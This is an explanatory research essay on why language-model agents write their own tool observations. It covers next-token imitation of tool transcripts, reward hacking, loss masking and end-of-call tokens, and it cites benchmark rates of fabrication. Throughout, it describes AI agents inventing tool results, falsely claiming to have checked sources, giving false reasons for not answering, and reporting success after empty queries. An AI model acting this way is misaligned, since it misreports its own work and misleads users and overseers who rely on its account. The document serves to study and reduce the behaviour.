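# Pretraining imitation as a cause of language models writing their own tool observations

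## Who writes what in an agent transcript, and three kinds of invented tool result

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It cannot look anything up on its own, so developers connect it to tools such as a search engine, a calculator or a company database. A program called the harness reads the model's output. When the model requests a tool, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. An agent is a model working in such a loop.

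The loop relies on the model stopping after the request. Some models instead write the tool's reply themselves and then answer from it as if the tool had run. One explanation is that training has rewarded answers that look well researched, and an invented reply helps an answer look that way. A competing explanation is that the model has learned from many records of tool use in which a reply follows each request, and it continues that pattern without reward playing any role.

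Here is a complete exchange of the ordinary kind, about a made-up town library.

| Text in the transcript | Who puts it there |
|---|---|
| When does Harwick library close on Friday? | The user, by way of the harness |
| search("Harwick library opening hours") | The model |
| Harwick Library. Mon–Thu 9:00–19:00, Fri 9:00–16:00 | The harness, from the search tool |
| It closes at 4 p.m. on Friday. | The model |

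The line with the opening hours is the *tool observation*, the text a tool returns after a call. Software, not the model, inserts this text into the context.

The model receives the whole exchange as a single sequence of tokens rather than a table, with instructions and tool descriptions first. *OpaqueToolsBench* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in two steps. Given a query $q$ and descriptions of the tools $\mathcal{T}$, the model $M$ samples a continuation $s \sim P_M(s \mid q, \mathcal{T})$, which may contain a call $c$ (a tool's name plus arguments). The system executes the call, obtains a result $r$ and appends it. The model then samples the rest from $P_M(s' \mid q, \mathcal{T}, c, r)$.

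That second expression does not include the source of $r$. If generation continues past the call, the model samples some $\hat{r}$ from $P_M(\cdot \mid q, \mathcal{T}, c)$ and then an answer from $P_M(s' \mid q, \mathcal{T}, c, \hat{r})$. It computes the answer the same way it would if a search engine had supplied the text.

Role labels help only up to a point. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a format for the Allen Institute for AI's open models in which tool calls sit between tags inside the assistant's turn and tool outputs arrive in a separate "environment" role. But the role label is also made of tokens, which a model can in principle emit. The model stays out of the tool's turn either because it has learned to end its own turn after a call or because the harness cuts generation off at a stop string such as "Observation:". *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge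 Proofs* (2026) proposes a check that does not depend on the text. The software that runs the tool signs each result with a key the model never receives, so a reference to a call that never happened has no valid receipt.

### The training stages, and where reward comes in

Knowing when in training the behaviour appears helps show whether imitation or reward produces it. Olmo 3 is a convenient example of the usual order of training stages because its developers released the data and checkpoints from every stage.

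In *pretraining*, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token over trillions of tokens of web pages, code and papers (up to 5.9 trillion for Olmo 3), which produces a base model. *Mid-training* keeps the same objective but uses a smaller, selected dataset. Olmo 3's team chose 100 billion tokens to strengthen code, maths and question answering. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the model still predicts next tokens, but in example transcripts of an assistant at work, and a loss mask usually restricts the learning to the assistant's own tokens. *Preference training* uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. In *reinforcement learning*, the model generates its own responses, a scorer scores each one, and training raises the probability of those that beat their group's average. Olmo 3's scorers compare a maths answer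 with a reference, run test cases on code, check a response against the prompt's constraints, or have another language model grade a chat reply between 0 and 1.

Only reinforcement learning uses a reward in the strict sense. Preference training falls in between, because no scorer grades the model's new attempts, but the training pairs still show which response was judged better. A clean test of imitation therefore has to stop training before the preference stage.

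*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) reports that pretraining corpora usually contain almost no agent interactions. Its mid-training recipe adds about 39 billion tokens of these interactions, in more than a million trajectories with 30 million tool calls, and excludes the tools' responses from the loss. "Pretraining imitation" is therefore a slightly loose name. For recent models, much of the imitation of actual agent transcripts must happen in mid-training and SFT, while ordinary pretraining contributes text that only resembles tool exchanges.

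About 29,000 of the tool-use trajectories in Olmo 3's SFT data record real calls to real services. For another 200,000, Ettinger and colleagues prompted language models to write the user's queries, the assistant's messages and the environment's responses, including every tool observation. The reinforcement learning prompts cover instruction following, maths, coding and general chat, with no separate category for tool use, so the model's tool-calling habits presumably come mostly from the earlier stages.

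Reward may still have influenced those earlier stages indirectly. The teachers that wrote the Olmo 3 trajectories include GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, commercial models that have very likely been through reinforcement learning. A student that copies their transcripts could pick up a habit that reward created in the teacher. An experiment on the student can rule out reward in the student's own training but not in the teacher's.

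### Three behaviours that the word "fabrication" covers

People use "fabricated tool result" for at least three different events. The library question separates them.

In a **self-written observation**, the model generates text where the tool's returned text belongs. For example, it writes a search call and, instead of stopping for the result, continues with "Harwick Library. Mon–Fri 9:00–17:00", perhaps under the same label the harness would have used. The invented hours appear in the context just as real ones would, and the model then answers that the library closes at 5 p.m.

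In a **narrated result**, the model writes in its answer that it got something from a tool that never ran, but it doesn't write out an observation. For example, it might write, "I checked the library's website, and it closes at 5 p.m. on Friday."

In **fabrication after tool failure**, the tool runs and the harness inserts the result, but the result is useless. The search returns a page on which the Friday hours are unreadable, and the model answers "5 p.m." anyway.

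A reader can tell the three apart from a full log by checking whether the tool ran and, if it did not, whether the model wrote something in the slot for its output. Published categories often merge them. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), a benchmark for tool-using agents, has an entry called "fabricated observation" and supports it with two software bug reports. In one, a model ignored the stop string "Observation:" and made up a tool response. In the other, a model claimed to have data without calling the tool. By the definitions above, the first is a self-written observation and the second is a narrated result. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) comes closer to the distinction. Its taxonomy of failures in coding assistants separates unsupported claims of having acted (86 cases), which it calls "deception", from forged evidence such as fake terminal logs (53 cases), which it calls "fabrication".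 But "deception" suggests an intention, which makes it a poor label when one is trying to find the cause.

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) provides the best available counts of answers that report a tool result when no tool returned one. Gurram ran 13 mostly older models on simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools, and marked a trace when the log held no tool output but the final answer asserted a tool-derived result. The rate ranged from 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 38.5% for Gemini-2.0-Flash and 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. These rates are lower bounds because the rule missed about a third of the cases that a language-model judge flagged.

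The harness was responsible for much of this, because it set no stop string and gave priority to a final answer wherever one appeared. Of the 469 traces in which a proprietary model made no executed call, 462 contained an action and a final answer in the same completion, so the episode ended before the action could run. Qwen2.5-14B issued tool calls in 61% of traces with this harness and in 93.5% with its native function-calling format.

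Gurram's figures may combine narrated results with observations the model wrote itself. The rule, as Gurram describes it, uses the log and the final answer but not what the model wrote between the action and the answer. Because no stop string was in force, some of those completions could well contain a self-written observation. A text search of the raw completions could separate the two kinds, and the separate rates would be useful.

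### When the tool runs and returns nothing usable

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) studies only the case where a real call fails. Its benchmark of 1,024 items covers 16 fictional internal systems (such as banking, inventory and medical results) and eight ways for a tool to fail, with eight items for each combination. Every question asks for an exact value that only the tool could supply. The harness forces a call on the first turn, and every call, including any retry, returns the same unusable payload. The main model tested is Gemini 2.5 Flash.

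Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model of the same family, gives each response one of four labels. Suppose a user asks for a bank balance and the tool returns a success status with "#Zx!!" where the balance should be. An *honest report* gives no balance and explains that the returned value is unreadable. An *unfaithful refusal* gives no balance but offers a false reason, such as that the assistant can't access account balances, even though the tool provides them. A *hedged* response passes on "#Zx!!" with a warning. A *fabrication* gives an invented balance, such as $4,182.30, or passes on "#Zx!!" as the balance with no warning. The main measure is the dishonest rate, $(N_F + N_U)/N$, where $N_F$ is the number of fabrications, $N_U$ the number of unfaithful refusals and $N$ the total number of trials.

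On the 688 items where the requested value lay within the tool's declared scope, the dishonest rate was 10.17% under a neutral prompt and 14.10% under a prompt instructing the model to base its answer on the tool's output. Under the prompts shipped with three agent frameworks, it was 12.06% (smolagents), 13.41% (LlamaIndex) and 24.67% (CrewAI). Sethi and colleagues measured the last two with a simpler single-turn procedure, so close comparison with the other rates is unreliable. The dishonest rate depended far more on whether the tool's reply indicated the failure than on the prompt.

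| What the tool returned | Dishonest rate, deployment prompt |
|---|---|
| Success status, value redacted | 45.3% |
| Success status, value corrupted | 23.3% |
| Success status, value out of date or unavailable | 18.6% |
| Success status, needed field missing | 14.0% |
| Success status, empty result | 8.1% |
| Success status, reply cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| Error status (server error or timeout) | 0.0% |

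The highest rates in this table should be read with care, because "fabrication" here includes relaying, and the two failure types with those rates are the ones that leave something in the answer field to relay. Repeating "[REDACTED]" as though it were a stock quantity is a bad answer, but it differs from making up a number, and these rates do not separate the two. The tools are stubs, the judge is from the same family as the main model, and the check against human labels used 30 items and one annotator. Three other models, tested under fewer conditions, also fabricated more under the deployment prompt than under the neutral one.

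Sethi and colleagues appended an instruction to the prompt telling the model to print a status line, either OK or FAILED, before answering, and the dishonest rate fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. Much of the problem seems to have been that the original prompt gave the model no recognised way to report a failure.

*The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes an industrial example of this. An agent built on Qwen3-32B received a question about defects at a bonding station and called its analytics tool with an identifier it had made up. The query returned no rows. The agent reported excellent quality at the station and said it had detected no non-conformances.

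The harness wrote the tool's output in every trial, so the 14% doesn't measure how often models write their own observations. But if a model answers honestly after an observation that reads "error" and often carelessly after one that reads "ok", it is likely to rely on a self-written observation that looks like a success without questioning it, though the benchmark didn't test this inference.

All three definitions exclude a related error, in which a tool returns a valid result but the model misreads it. The model's answer then contradicts the result, embellishes it or leaves out part of it. *ToolHACE* (2026) provides labelled examples.

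### Hard cases

Some researchers ask a model to play the tool. *PhGPO* (2026), a method for training agents on long sequences of tool calls, executes no real calls and instead sends each one to a large Qwen model that returns a plausible reply. *Multi-Mission Tool Bench* (2025) prompts a model to act as an external tool and return realistic data with no placeholders. Such output may be identical word for word to a self-written observation, but it isn't one, because the harness inserts text that the agent didn't write, and the simulator is writing the reply its instructions call for. These set-ups show that language models can write convincing tool output when asked, an ability that any account of self-written observations must assume.

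Simulation that nobody asked for is harder to classify. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), on diagnosing faults in cloud systems, has a code for a model that states it cannot call its tools, assumes that the log shows a refused connection, and then treats the refused connection as fact in its conclusion. The assumption alone is harmless because any reader can see that it is an assumption. If the final answer drops the word "assume", the case becomes a narrated result. If the model also writes the assumed log in the tool's slot, it has written an observation as well.

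A chat assistant with no tools sometimes prints a block of code followed by a block headed "output". *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) found conversations in which the assistant presented invented output as the result of running the code, and distinguishes these from answers that state what a short program would give without mentioning execution. The same distinction applies here. Without a harness, there is no slot for a tool's text, so the output block is not a self-written observation in the strict sense. It is a narrated result if the assistant claims to have run the code, and otherwise a prediction, which may be correct. For the imitation explanation, though, this is the ordinary chat behaviour closest to a self-written observation, because programming tutorials also print code followed by its output.

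Lastly, a model might recommend a biography and add that it spent the weekend reading it. The statement is false, and the model very probably learned to say such things by imitating human reviewers. The example supports the general point that next-token training can produce first-person claims that are untrue of the model, but it doesn't support the claim that models copy the tool's side of an agent transcript.

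The same doubt applies, less obviously, to narrated results. People often write "I checked the website" on forums, so a model could have learned it from them, from agent transcripts, or from both. A self-written observation has fewer possible sources, because a returned record with the right field names, under the right label, directly after a call, resembles very little besides tool transcripts, logs and documentation. Self-written observations are therefore better evidence than narrated results, but their rates are the hardest to find.

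### The imitation hypothesis in two strengths

The imitation hypothesis is that next-token training on tool-use transcripts is enough to make a model produce self-written observations, without any reward for producing them.

That is the weak form, a claim of sufficiency. A single clean demonstration would establish it, in which a model that has seen tool-use transcripts, but has had no preference training or reinforcement learning, writes a call and then an observation when nothing external stops it. Evidence against the weak form would be that such models reliably stop without outside intervention, or write something other than an observation.

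The strong form holds that imitation is the main cause of self-written observations in deployed models. The demonstration just described would not establish this, because deployed models have been through every later stage of training, and their makers have had the means and motive to train the behaviour out. If the behaviour is still there, it may have survived from imitation, or reward may have brought it back. The second possibility is a form of reward hacking, in which a model scores well on the measure used as reward while doing worse at what the measure stands for. Testing the strong form requires comparing the same model before and after training on reward, under the same harness. The rates from Gurram and from Sethi and colleagues cannot provide this comparison, because they come almost entirely from finished models at a single point in time.

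The two causes can also act together. Reinforcement learning works on responses that the model already produces occasionally, so imitation might lead the model to write some observations itself, and reward might then make this common. A model might also write observations freely as a base model, stop during supervised fine-tuning, and start again under a reward that doesn't depend on whether a tool ran. The weak form would be true of that model, but the strong form would be false.

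## How next-token prediction teaches a model to write the tool's turn

Write a tool-use transcript as $x, a_1, o_1, a_2, o_2, \dots, a_T, o_T$. Here $x$ is the user's request together with the instructions and tool descriptions, $a_t$ is what the agent writes at step $t$ (usually a call), and $o_t$ is the observation that comes back. In pretraining, the model $P_M$ reads the whole thing as one document, and training lowers the negative log of the probability that the model gives to it. By the chain rule of probability, that loss splits into three parts:

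$$-\log P_M(x) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_M(a_t \mid h_t) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_M(o_t \mid h_t, a_t)$$

where $h_t$ is everything before step $t$. The first sum trains the model to write the agent's part and the second trains it to write the tool's part. The training program doesn't make this split. It adds up the loss over tokens, all with the same weight, and nothing in the formula records that an agent wrote $a_1$ and a search engine wrote $o_1$. A model that finds the library's opening hours surprising after a search for them pays for it exactly as it would for a surprising call.

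The tool's part of a trajectory can be much longer than the agent's. *SoFT* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning methods, describes a corpus of agent trajectories in which the assistant wrote 7.3 million of the 53.6 million tokens, or about 14%. The rest includes user text, system prompts and tool descriptions as well as observations, so observations make up at most 86% of the corpus. The paper's fine-tuning uses only the assistant's tokens. If a model were pretrained on the same files with no mask, most of its loss would come from text that the agent didn't write.

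The saved transcript also omits the wait between a tool call and its result. In the original run, the agent stopped while a program executed the call, but a model can't learn this from the transcript unless the format includes a token for the end of the agent's turn. The result directly follows the call, so the correct prediction after a call is text that looks like a tool result. That text becomes a fabrication when someone uses the model's output as the record of what an agent did.

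Some developers deliberately train models to make this prediction. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents language models whose task is to predict the next observation from the history and the current action, which corresponds to the second sum in the formula. The Qwen team used more than 10 million trajectories from seven kinds of environment, including search engines, terminals and Android phones.

### Documents in which a result follows a request

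A model can learn that results follow requests without seeing agent transcripts, because programmers have published records with this pattern for decades. The table gives a made-up example of each main kind.

| Kind of document | The request | What follows it in the file |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreter session | `>>> round(7 / 3, 2)` | `2.33` |
| Notebook | a code cell with `len(loans)` | an output cell with `1482` |
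| Terminal log | `$ wc -l loans.csv` | `1483 loans.csv` |
| Doctest | `>>> initials("Harwick Library")` | `'HL'` |
| ReAct transcript | `Action: search[Harwick library hours]` | `Observation: Harwick Library. Mon–Thu 9:00–19:00 ...` |
| Published agent trace | a structured call to `read_file` | a tool message with the file's contents |

A doctest is an example in a function's documentation that a test program can run to check that the result still matches the documented one. The programmer may well type the expected result by hand, so one person can write both the request and the reply. ReAct ("Reason + Act") is a prompting method in which an agent alternates between a thought, an action and an observation. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) describes the three as fields "which the LLM is prompted to complete". Taken literally, this means the model completes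 the observation too, although in a working system the harness supplies it.

The best-documented case is the notebook, a file that mixes text, code and the results of running the code. A notebook keeps each code cell's outputs in the same record as its code, as *Understanding Feedback Mechanisms in Machine Learning Jupyter Notebooks* (2024) explains. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), on an open family of code models, describes turning notebooks into chains of text, code and outputs, with a special marker before each output. A model trained on these chains with ordinary next-token prediction learns to produce both the marker and the output that follows. The marker shows where an output begins, much as the label "Observation:" does in a ReAct transcript.

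There are few counts of how often notebook code comes with its output. *StarCoder* (2023), on the models before StarCoder 2, reports 1,045,605 notebooks in its structured training set, which keeps the cell outputs. This is a count of notebooks, and many code cells print nothing. StarCoder 2's notebooks from the data-science site Kaggle have no output cells. *Notably Inaccessible* (2023), a study of how well notebooks work for blind readers, started with 92,050 Python notebooks and discarded 57% of them as having no outputs. That figure probably overstates the share without outputs, because the study kept only notebooks with at least one graphical output, and some of the discarded ones may have printed text.

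Nobody seems to have published a count of interpreter sessions, doctests, terminal logs or ReAct transcripts in an open pretraining corpus. *Unlocking Implicit Experience* (2026) comes fairly close. Its method, GEM, uses a classifier to find text in a large web corpus that describes a multi-step procedure, then has a model rewrite the procedure as a tool-use trajectory. But the text it looks for need not be a transcript, and could be instructions for renewing a passport. A rough count of transcripts wouldn't be hard to make, because a text search for a line that begins with Python's prompt, followed by a line that doesn't, would find most interpreter sessions and doctests.

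Newer training sets contain records that developers made for training. *CWM* (2025) describes mid-training a code model called Code World Model on records of agents working in isolated Linux environments and on line-by-line traces of Python programs. *Debugging code world models* (2026) gives a small example of such a trace, in which the program calls a function with the argument 3. The trace lists the statement, the state of the variables ($x$ is 3), the next statement, and the new state, in that order. The model learns to predict both the statements and the states.

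### Why an invented value looks right and is usually wrong

Pretraining data contains far more evidence about the form of a tool result than about its content. For example, thousands of pages show how libraries list their opening hours, but perhaps only one gives the hours of the Harwick library.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that pretraining leads to errors of this sort even when the training data contain none. They compare writing a response with the easier task of judging one. In the judging task, half of the responses are valid examples from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random, and the model has to label each. A base model can do this by checking whether it gives the response more than a certain threshold probability. The result is

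$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} \;-\; \frac{\max_c |\mathcal{V}_c|}{\min_c |\mathcal{E}_c|} \;-\; \delta$$

where $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model writes an error, $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is its error rate on the judging task, and $\mathcal{V}_c$ and $\mathcal{E}_c$ are the valid and the wrong responses to a prompt $c$. The last term, $\delta$, measures how badly calibrated the model is at the threshold.

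Suppose the prompt asks for somebody's birthday. There are 364 wrong dates and only two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the fraction is tiny. Kalai and colleagues argue that $\delta$ is also small after pretraining, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would lower the loss, and training would presumably have found it. Since both quantities are small, it follows that a model which can't recognise the wrong dates will write them.

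For facts with no pattern behind them, they also derive a lower bound on the error rate that one could in principle compute from the training data. The bound is roughly the *singleton rate*, the fraction of training examples whose question occurs exactly once with a real answer. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data occur exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

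The proof fits tool observations well, though they weren't its subject. People use tools to look up things a model can't have memorised, such as today's account balance or the contents of a private file. Without the tool, the model can only guess from the spread of values in similar records. An invented balance will be right one time in a million if a million amounts are equally likely. An invented closing time for a library will be right fairly often if only six times are plausible, which probably makes the habit of inventing observations harder to notice.

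In the theory, a response that admits ignorance is also valid, and a calibrated model produces such responses as often as they appear in the training data. For a tool, the equivalents are an empty result, such as "no results found", and an error message. So if nine in ten searches in the training transcripts returned a value, the model should write a value about nine times in ten, even when it has nothing to base the value on.

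The theory doesn't cover stale values. *Innovation* (2026), which extends Kalai and Vempala's earlier framework, points out that the framework has no notion of truth beyond the documents, so a statement counts as a fact if the document distribution contains it. Opening hours copied from an old web page would count as a fact even if the library has since changed them.

### Reasoning from a result that never arrived

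A wrong value would do less harm if the model later treated it as a guess. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain why a sequence model tends not to do this.

Their main example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. Let $\theta$ be the number of the box with the prize, either 1 or 2 with equal probability. An expert knows $\theta$ and always opens the box with the prize. A model learns from records of the expert's choice $a$ and the opened box's contents, which don't include $\theta$. When the model only watches the expert open box 1, it correctly concludes that the prize is there, so $P(\theta = 1 \mid a = 1) = 1$.

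Now let the model choose. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. It then applies the same formula to its own choice and concludes with certainty that box 1 holds the prize. The correct probability is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a *self-delusion*. The remedy in principle is to treat the model's own choice as an intervention, written $\text{do}(a)$, which carries no information about facts that were settled earlier:

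$$P(\theta = 1 \mid a = 1) = 1 \qquad\text{but}\qquad P(\theta = 1 \mid \text{do}(a = 1)) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The library question works the same way. Let $\theta$ be the real closing time on Friday, with 4 p.m. and 5 p.m. equally likely as far as the model can tell. In the training transcripts, a search engine looked the time up, so an observation that reads "17:00" is strong evidence that the library closes at five. When the model writes the observation itself, it samples "17:00" about half the time, and its next predictions depend on that text as they would on a real result. Its format allows nothing else, because a sequence predictor of this kind receives its own tokens and everyone else's as the same symbols. Ortega and colleagues remark that a symbol $x$ and its intervened version $\text{do}(x)$ should be treated as two different symbols, but an ordinary vocabulary has only one symbol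 for both.

They also simulated the effect with a five-armed slot machine in which one arm pays out more often than the others. The simulated player imitated an expert who usually picks the best arm. When the player treated its own past choices as evidence, it tended to repeat them. In the three 20-round runs they show, it settled on arms 3, 1 and 2, and only arm 1 was the best. When it treated its choices as interventions, it explored for longer and was mostly playing arm 1 by the end of all three runs.

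The effect depends on information missing from the context. If the context already determines the answer, as with 7 divided by 3, a self-written observation carries no false evidence, provided the model calculates correctly. Ortega and colleagues expect the problem to be negligible wherever the real observations are informative enough. This applies to an agent that has already read the library's page and writes a redundant second search result, but not to one that has read nothing.

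*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to language models. In its example, a model is asked who wrote a research paper, is uncertain, and guesses "Maxwell". The context then states that Maxwell is the author, and later text builds on that statement. The example is an illustration, not a measurement, and neither paper tests a language model with tools.

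In another example from Douglas and colleagues, which may matter more for tools, a stock trader with private information always trades in the profitable direction. A model trained on the trader's records without that information trades at random but predicts a profit every time, because every trade in its data made one. Collections of agent trajectories have some of this bias, since developers tend to keep successful runs. The corpus in *SoFT* includes a published set of successful trajectories, and Singhal and colleagues filter out unfinished runs and malformed calls. Such data contains fewer calls that return nothing useful than a real agent makes, so the observations a model trained on it writes for itself should lean towards useful results, even without a reward. This would be easy to check, but it remains a guess as far as the published work goes.

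### The model as a simulator

One view, which spread among writers on AI alignment from 2022, treats the language model as a *simulator*. On this view, the network is a rule for continuing text, and the assistant, the user and the search engine are things that appear in the text when the rule runs. None of them is the network, so a search result written by the model is not a case of the assistant pretending to be a search engine and then being fooled by it. Shanahan and others put forward a related view in 2023, which Douglas and colleagues summarise as a language model playing a weighted mixture of all the agents that fit the context so far.

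On the simulator view, the same computation produces the assistant's lines and the tool's lines, so we don't need a motive to explain why a model writes the tool's lines. Those lines come next after a call, so we instead need to explain why the model ever stops before writing them.

It also suggests that a simulated tool's results should be consistent with earlier steps. For example, a file that the agent created two steps earlier should appear in a later directory listing. The terminal model in *Qwen-AgentWorld* works to this standard. One of its prompts describes a Linux machine with 2 GB of free disk space and specifies that a large software package should finish downloading and then fail while unpacking, with the partial download still visible afterwards. But the Qwen team trained that model specifically for simulation, partly with reinforcement learning, so it can't show how well ordinary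 pretraining teaches a model to do this.

A general model can partly imitate a tool when given suitable instructions. *Democratizing Tool Learning* (2026) trains agents in environments that an 8-billion-parameter language model simulates in full. The prompt tells the simulator to use concrete data, for example "ProjectReport 2024 Q1.pdf" instead of "file1.txt". Presumably someone added that line because the model had been writing "file1.txt". If so, placeholders may help identify some of the observations that a model wrote itself.

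Real tools also time out and return empty pages, so a model that imitates them should occasionally invent a failure. A model trained to give impressive answers has no obvious reason to do so. Invented failures would thus be evidence for imitation, but their absence would be only weak evidence against it, because developers remove many failed runs from the data.

The simulator view describes a model trained only to predict, so it fits a base model much better than a finished assistant, whose later training has changed what it writes.

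### The argument in four premises

The imitation hypothesis needs all of the following.

1. The training data contain documents in which a tool's reply follows a request.
2. The training objective makes no distinction between the author of the request and the author of the reply.
3. A tool call in a familiar format brings out the pattern.
4. Later training does not remove it completely.

The first premise is close to certain for notebooks and terminal logs, but less certain for agent transcripts. Singhal and colleagues report that ordinary pretraining corpora contain hardly any agent transcripts. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), which describes a model for command-line agents, likewise reports that suitable trajectories are scarce and concentrated in a few tasks and environments. A handful of examples among trillions of tokens may not teach a model much, but developers who find a shortage tend to fix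 it. The IQuest-Q1 team built more than a million task instances, ran an agent on each and kept the valid, complete trajectories for mid-training.

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) gives a reason to include tool-use data in pretraining. It reports that a checkpoint with no tool-use training did much worse than a comparable Qwen base model on most agent benchmarks, after both had received the same introductory agent training. Adding synthetic tool-use data during pretraining closed much of the gap. This supports the first premise but complicates any test of the hypothesis, because the added data include trajectories from the developers' own reinforcement learning runs. Reward can therefore influence even a base model indirectly, through the model that produced those trajectories.

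A good predictor very likely encodes who is speaking, since a search engine and an assistant write differently. This is a weak objection to the second premise, because training uses that information to make predictions of every part more accurate, including the tool's. A model that can identify exactly where the search engine's text begins is better able to write it. A more practical objection is that developers can leave observations out of the loss. Singhal and colleagues do so because training on tool responses made their results worse after supervised fine-tuning.

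Practice varies on this, however. CWM's developers included the environment's responses in mid-training so that the model would learn what code does when it runs. The Qwen team reports that training on observations before the usual agent training improved results on seven agent benchmarks. None of the published recipes described here involve masking the outputs in notebooks that come from a web crawl.

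The third premise is the weakest part of the argument from old documents. A notebook cell with `len(loans)` in it doesn't look much like a structured call that follows several pages of instructions, and what a model learned from the first may not transfer to the second. Singhal and colleagues note that traces from one agent framework transfer poorly to others. That finding concerns skill at using tools, but the habit of writing observations could be just as tied to its format. The corpus they built to address the problem weakens the objection for newer models, since it covers more than ten frameworks, including the widely used coding agents Codex and Claude Code, and each trajectory keeps its framework's instructions and tool definitions. There is also some behavioural evidence: in Gurram's plain-text ReAct harness, models often kept writing after a tool call until they reached a final answer,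 when nothing cut them off. If the premise is right, run-on rates should be highest in formats that resemble public transcripts and lowest in formats that a developer invented for one model.

The fourth premise faces a theoretical objection. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining a predictive model on its own actions eliminates self-delusions, and they note that reinforcement learning from human feedback is a process of this general kind. A released assistant has had a great deal of this training, so by that reasoning it should no longer write the tool's turn.

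The proof covers a small world with finitely many states, in the limit of endless retraining, and the experiments use simple games. The proof also requires feedback from the environment. A model that invents a library's closing time learns from the mistake only if the training process receives the real one. The proof shows that the model stops relying wrongly on its own output, but the model could still go on writing invented observations.

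Kalai and colleagues give a further reason to expect some invention to survive. If a grader awards one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", then guessing is never worse than abstaining, and it is better whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. This supports the fourth premise but somewhat weakens the strong form of the hypothesis. If invented results survive because graders favour guesses, then imitation explains the habit's origin, but reward helps explain why it persists.

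## What supervised fine-tuning adds: loss masks and the token that ends a call

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives developers their first good chance to remove the model's habit of writing its own tool observations, because SFT transcripts show an agent that makes a call and then stops so the tool can respond. Whether the model learns to stop there depends on which tokens count towards the loss. The loss mask gives each token a weight, usually 1 for the tokens the agent wrote and 0 for everything else. The model still reads tokens with a weight of 0 as context, but training doesn't correct its predictions of them.

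Here is a made-up transcript with two calls, in the order the model reads it. The developer chooses the weight λ on the observations.

| Piece of the transcript | Who wrote it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, tool descriptions and "Can I get a bus home after Harwick library closes on Friday?" | Developer and user | 0 |
| `search("Harwick library opening hours")` | Agent | 1 |
| End-of-call token | Agent | 1 |
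| Label that opens the tool's turn | Harness | 0 |
| Harwick Library. Mon–Thu 9:00–19:00, Fri 9:00–16:00 | Search tool | λ |
| Label that opens the agent's turn | Harness | 0 |
| `search("last bus from Harwick on Friday")` | Agent | 1 |
| End-of-call token | Agent | 1 |
| Label that opens the tool's turn | Harness | 0 |
| Route 14, last departure Fri 16:40 | Search tool | λ |
| Label that opens the agent's turn | Harness | 0 |
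| Yes. It closes at 4 p.m. and the last bus leaves at 4:40. | Agent | 1 |
| End-of-answer token | Agent | 1 |

The *end-of-call token* is a special token that the model emits after a tool call to hand control to the harness. In many chat formats, it is the same token that ends any assistant turn.

At the closing bracket of the first call, the correct next token is the end-of-call token, and training raises its probability. Because the probabilities at a position add up to 1, the other possible tokens become less likely, including any that would start an invented observation. One position later, the correct next token is the tool's label, which has a loss weight of 0 and so contributes nothing to training. In the whole transcript, the model is trained to stop after a call at only two positions.

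Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, write the loss with the weight λ as

$$\mathcal{L}_\lambda = -\frac{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{A}} \log P_M(y_i \mid y_{<i}) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i \in \mathcal{O}} \log P_M(y_i \mid y_{<i})}{|\mathcal{A}| + \lambda\,|\mathcal{O}|}$$

where $y_i$ is the token at position $i$, $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of positions with agent tokens and $\mathcal{O}$ the set with observation tokens. In the example, the end-of-call tokens belong to $\mathcal{A}$. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary action-only training. With λ at 1, an observation token counts as much as an agent token, and only the prompt stays out of the loss. The denominator keeps the loss on the same scale as λ changes.

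### Learning to stop is a separate lesson

Leaving observations out of the loss doesn't by itself stop a model from writing them, because a weight of 0 means the loss neither rewards nor penalizes those tokens. If a model could already write plausible search results before fine-tuning, the weight on the end-of-call token is what discourages it from doing so.

The two choices give four combinations. The table shows what the loss alone would lead one to expect, not what anyone has measured.

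| | End-of-call token in the loss | End-of-call token not in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Observations not in the loss** | The model learns to stop and gets no practice at writing observations. | The model learns to write calls but not to stop. Its next words depend on earlier training. |
| **Observations in the loss** | The model learns to stop. If generation continues anyway, it has had practice at writing what comes next. | The model learns to write calls and observations, but not the handover between them. |

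The top right case is worst when the developer has just added the end-of-call token to the vocabulary. The token did not appear in pretraining, so the base model presumably gives it very little probability, and fine-tuning doesn't raise that probability.

If the loss includes observation tokens, fine-tuning on a plain-text format with no end-of-call token, such as ReAct, trains the model to continue from its call into an observation. In a format with an end-of-call token, the same training teaches the model to write observations only after that token, when the harness has already taken over. This could still make the model more likely to write an observation before the token, since the same weights make both predictions, but the size of any such effect has to be measured.

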